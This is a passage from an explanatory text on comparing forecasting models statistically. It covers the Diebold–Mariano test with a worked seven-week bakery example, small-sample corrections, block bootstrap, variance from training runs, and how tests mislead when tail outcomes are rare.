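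The most favourable evidence for signature scores comes from electricity use during storms. For tropical storms, their model rankings had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 with those from a direct test of storm prediction, compared with 0.23 for CRPS, but there were only five such storms. For ordinary thunderstorms, which were more numerous, the plain quantile loss did best. Signature scores are a promising addition for data in which the order of events matters, but they need a power analysis like the one by Marcotte and colleagues.

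### Testing the difference over seven windows

The usual test uses paired differences. The evaluator scores both models on the same windows, averages within each window, and subtracts one model's score from the other's. Pairing removes variation common to both models, such as higher errors in a week that was hard to forecast.

Suppose the bread chain compares the weekly mean CRPS-sum of two models over seven weeks that do not overlap:

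| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 26 | 13 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 3 |

Model 2's average score is 23% lower than Model 1's, and its score is lower in six of the seven weeks. The mean difference is 3 loaves. The weekly differences have a standard deviation of 4.58, so the standard error of their mean is 4.58/√7 = 1.73, and the test statistic is 3/1.73 = 1.73. This is below the 2.45 needed for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level with seven weeks. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, is 0.13. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −1.2 to 7.2 loaves.

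Week 7 accounts for most of the mean difference, but it also makes the differences vary more. Without it, the mean difference falls from 3 to 1.3 loaves, yet the p-value also falls, to 0.06. If future weeks behaved like these seven, the chain would need about 20 weeks to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

The test above is a special case of the Diebold–Mariano test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995 for point forecasts and which works for any score. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the general statistic:

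$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\big)/n}},$$

where d̄ is the mean of the n differences, h is the number of steps ahead, γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences and γ̂ₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. The covariances matter when forecasts overlap, since one surprising day then affects several differences. For seven separate weeks with one difference each, h is 1 and the sum disappears.

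The original test compares DM with a normal distribution, which is too optimistic for small samples. For the bakery it gives 1.87 and a p-value of 0.06. The correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, as printed in *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), multiplies DM by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}.$$

Evaluators then use Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which again gives a statistic of 1.73 and a p-value of 0.13. Software implementations can differ. *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) describes a bug in which the code divided each covariance by the number of pairs instead of by n. The bug had no effect at h = 1, so it showed up only in tests with longer horizons.

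A block bootstrap avoids formulas by repeatedly drawing whole windows at random with replacement and recomputing the mean difference. Drawing whole weeks preserves the dependence between days in the same week. But seven windows are too few for this simple version. In the bakery example, only 0.2% of the resampled mean differences are zero or less, which would make Model 2's lead look almost certain. That figure is so low because every resample is drawn from the same seven weeks, only one of which favoured Model 1.

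Two models may differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference between them. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared neural networks with a naive forecast that repeats the last closing value of the S&P 500 share index. The naive forecast had the smaller squared error over 966 trading days, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the test set was too small to separate them.

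### More windows and more training runs

Adding windows is often easy. Marcotte and colleagues point out that the electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but evaluators typically use seven windows. Ziel and Berk recommend non-overlapping windows where the application allows them, because overlapping windows share outcomes and add less information.

More windows do not remove the luck of training, because the Diebold–Mariano test compares only the particular models that the evaluator happened to train. If each method has R training runs, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

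$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2}{R},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between windows and τ₁ and τ₂ are those of each method's average score between runs. With a single run, the second term stays the same however many windows the evaluator adds. The reverse also holds. Redhead and colleagues use paired t-tests over five seeds to decide which time-series model wins on each dataset, which accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of test period.

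Testing many pairs of models produces false positives. Twelve equally good models form 66 pairs, and about three of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

### When the test favours the wrong model

The Diebold–Mariano test can fail badly when the outcomes that matter are rare. Suppose we score forecasts for store A, where coach parties come on one day in a hundred, using the threshold-weighted CRPS for sales above 150 loaves. On every ordinary day, a forecaster who ignores coach parties scores 0, and one who gives them the correct 1% chance scores 0.015. A 28-day test has a 75% chance of containing no coach party. If it contains none, the difference in scores is the same every day, so its estimated variance is zero and the test statistic is infinite in favour of the forecaster who wrongly ignores coach parties.

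Coelho (2026) proves in *Comparing tail forecasts* that this happens in general for prediction intervals and extreme quantiles. Until an outcome falls outside one of two intervals, the difference in their scores depends only on their widths, so the narrower interval scores better. The effective sample size is the number of such outcomes, not the number of days. In simulations with 99% intervals over 250 days, the test significantly favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples. For forecasts of large losses on seven stock indices, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model and 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

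The problem is worst for scores that concentrate on the tails, such as the threshold-weighted CRPS or the loss at the 0.99 quantile. It affects the ordinary CRPS less, because that score depends on every day's outcome. Coelho found that the usual small-sample corrections do not solve the problem, but that a bootstrap that recomputes the standard error in every draw largely does.
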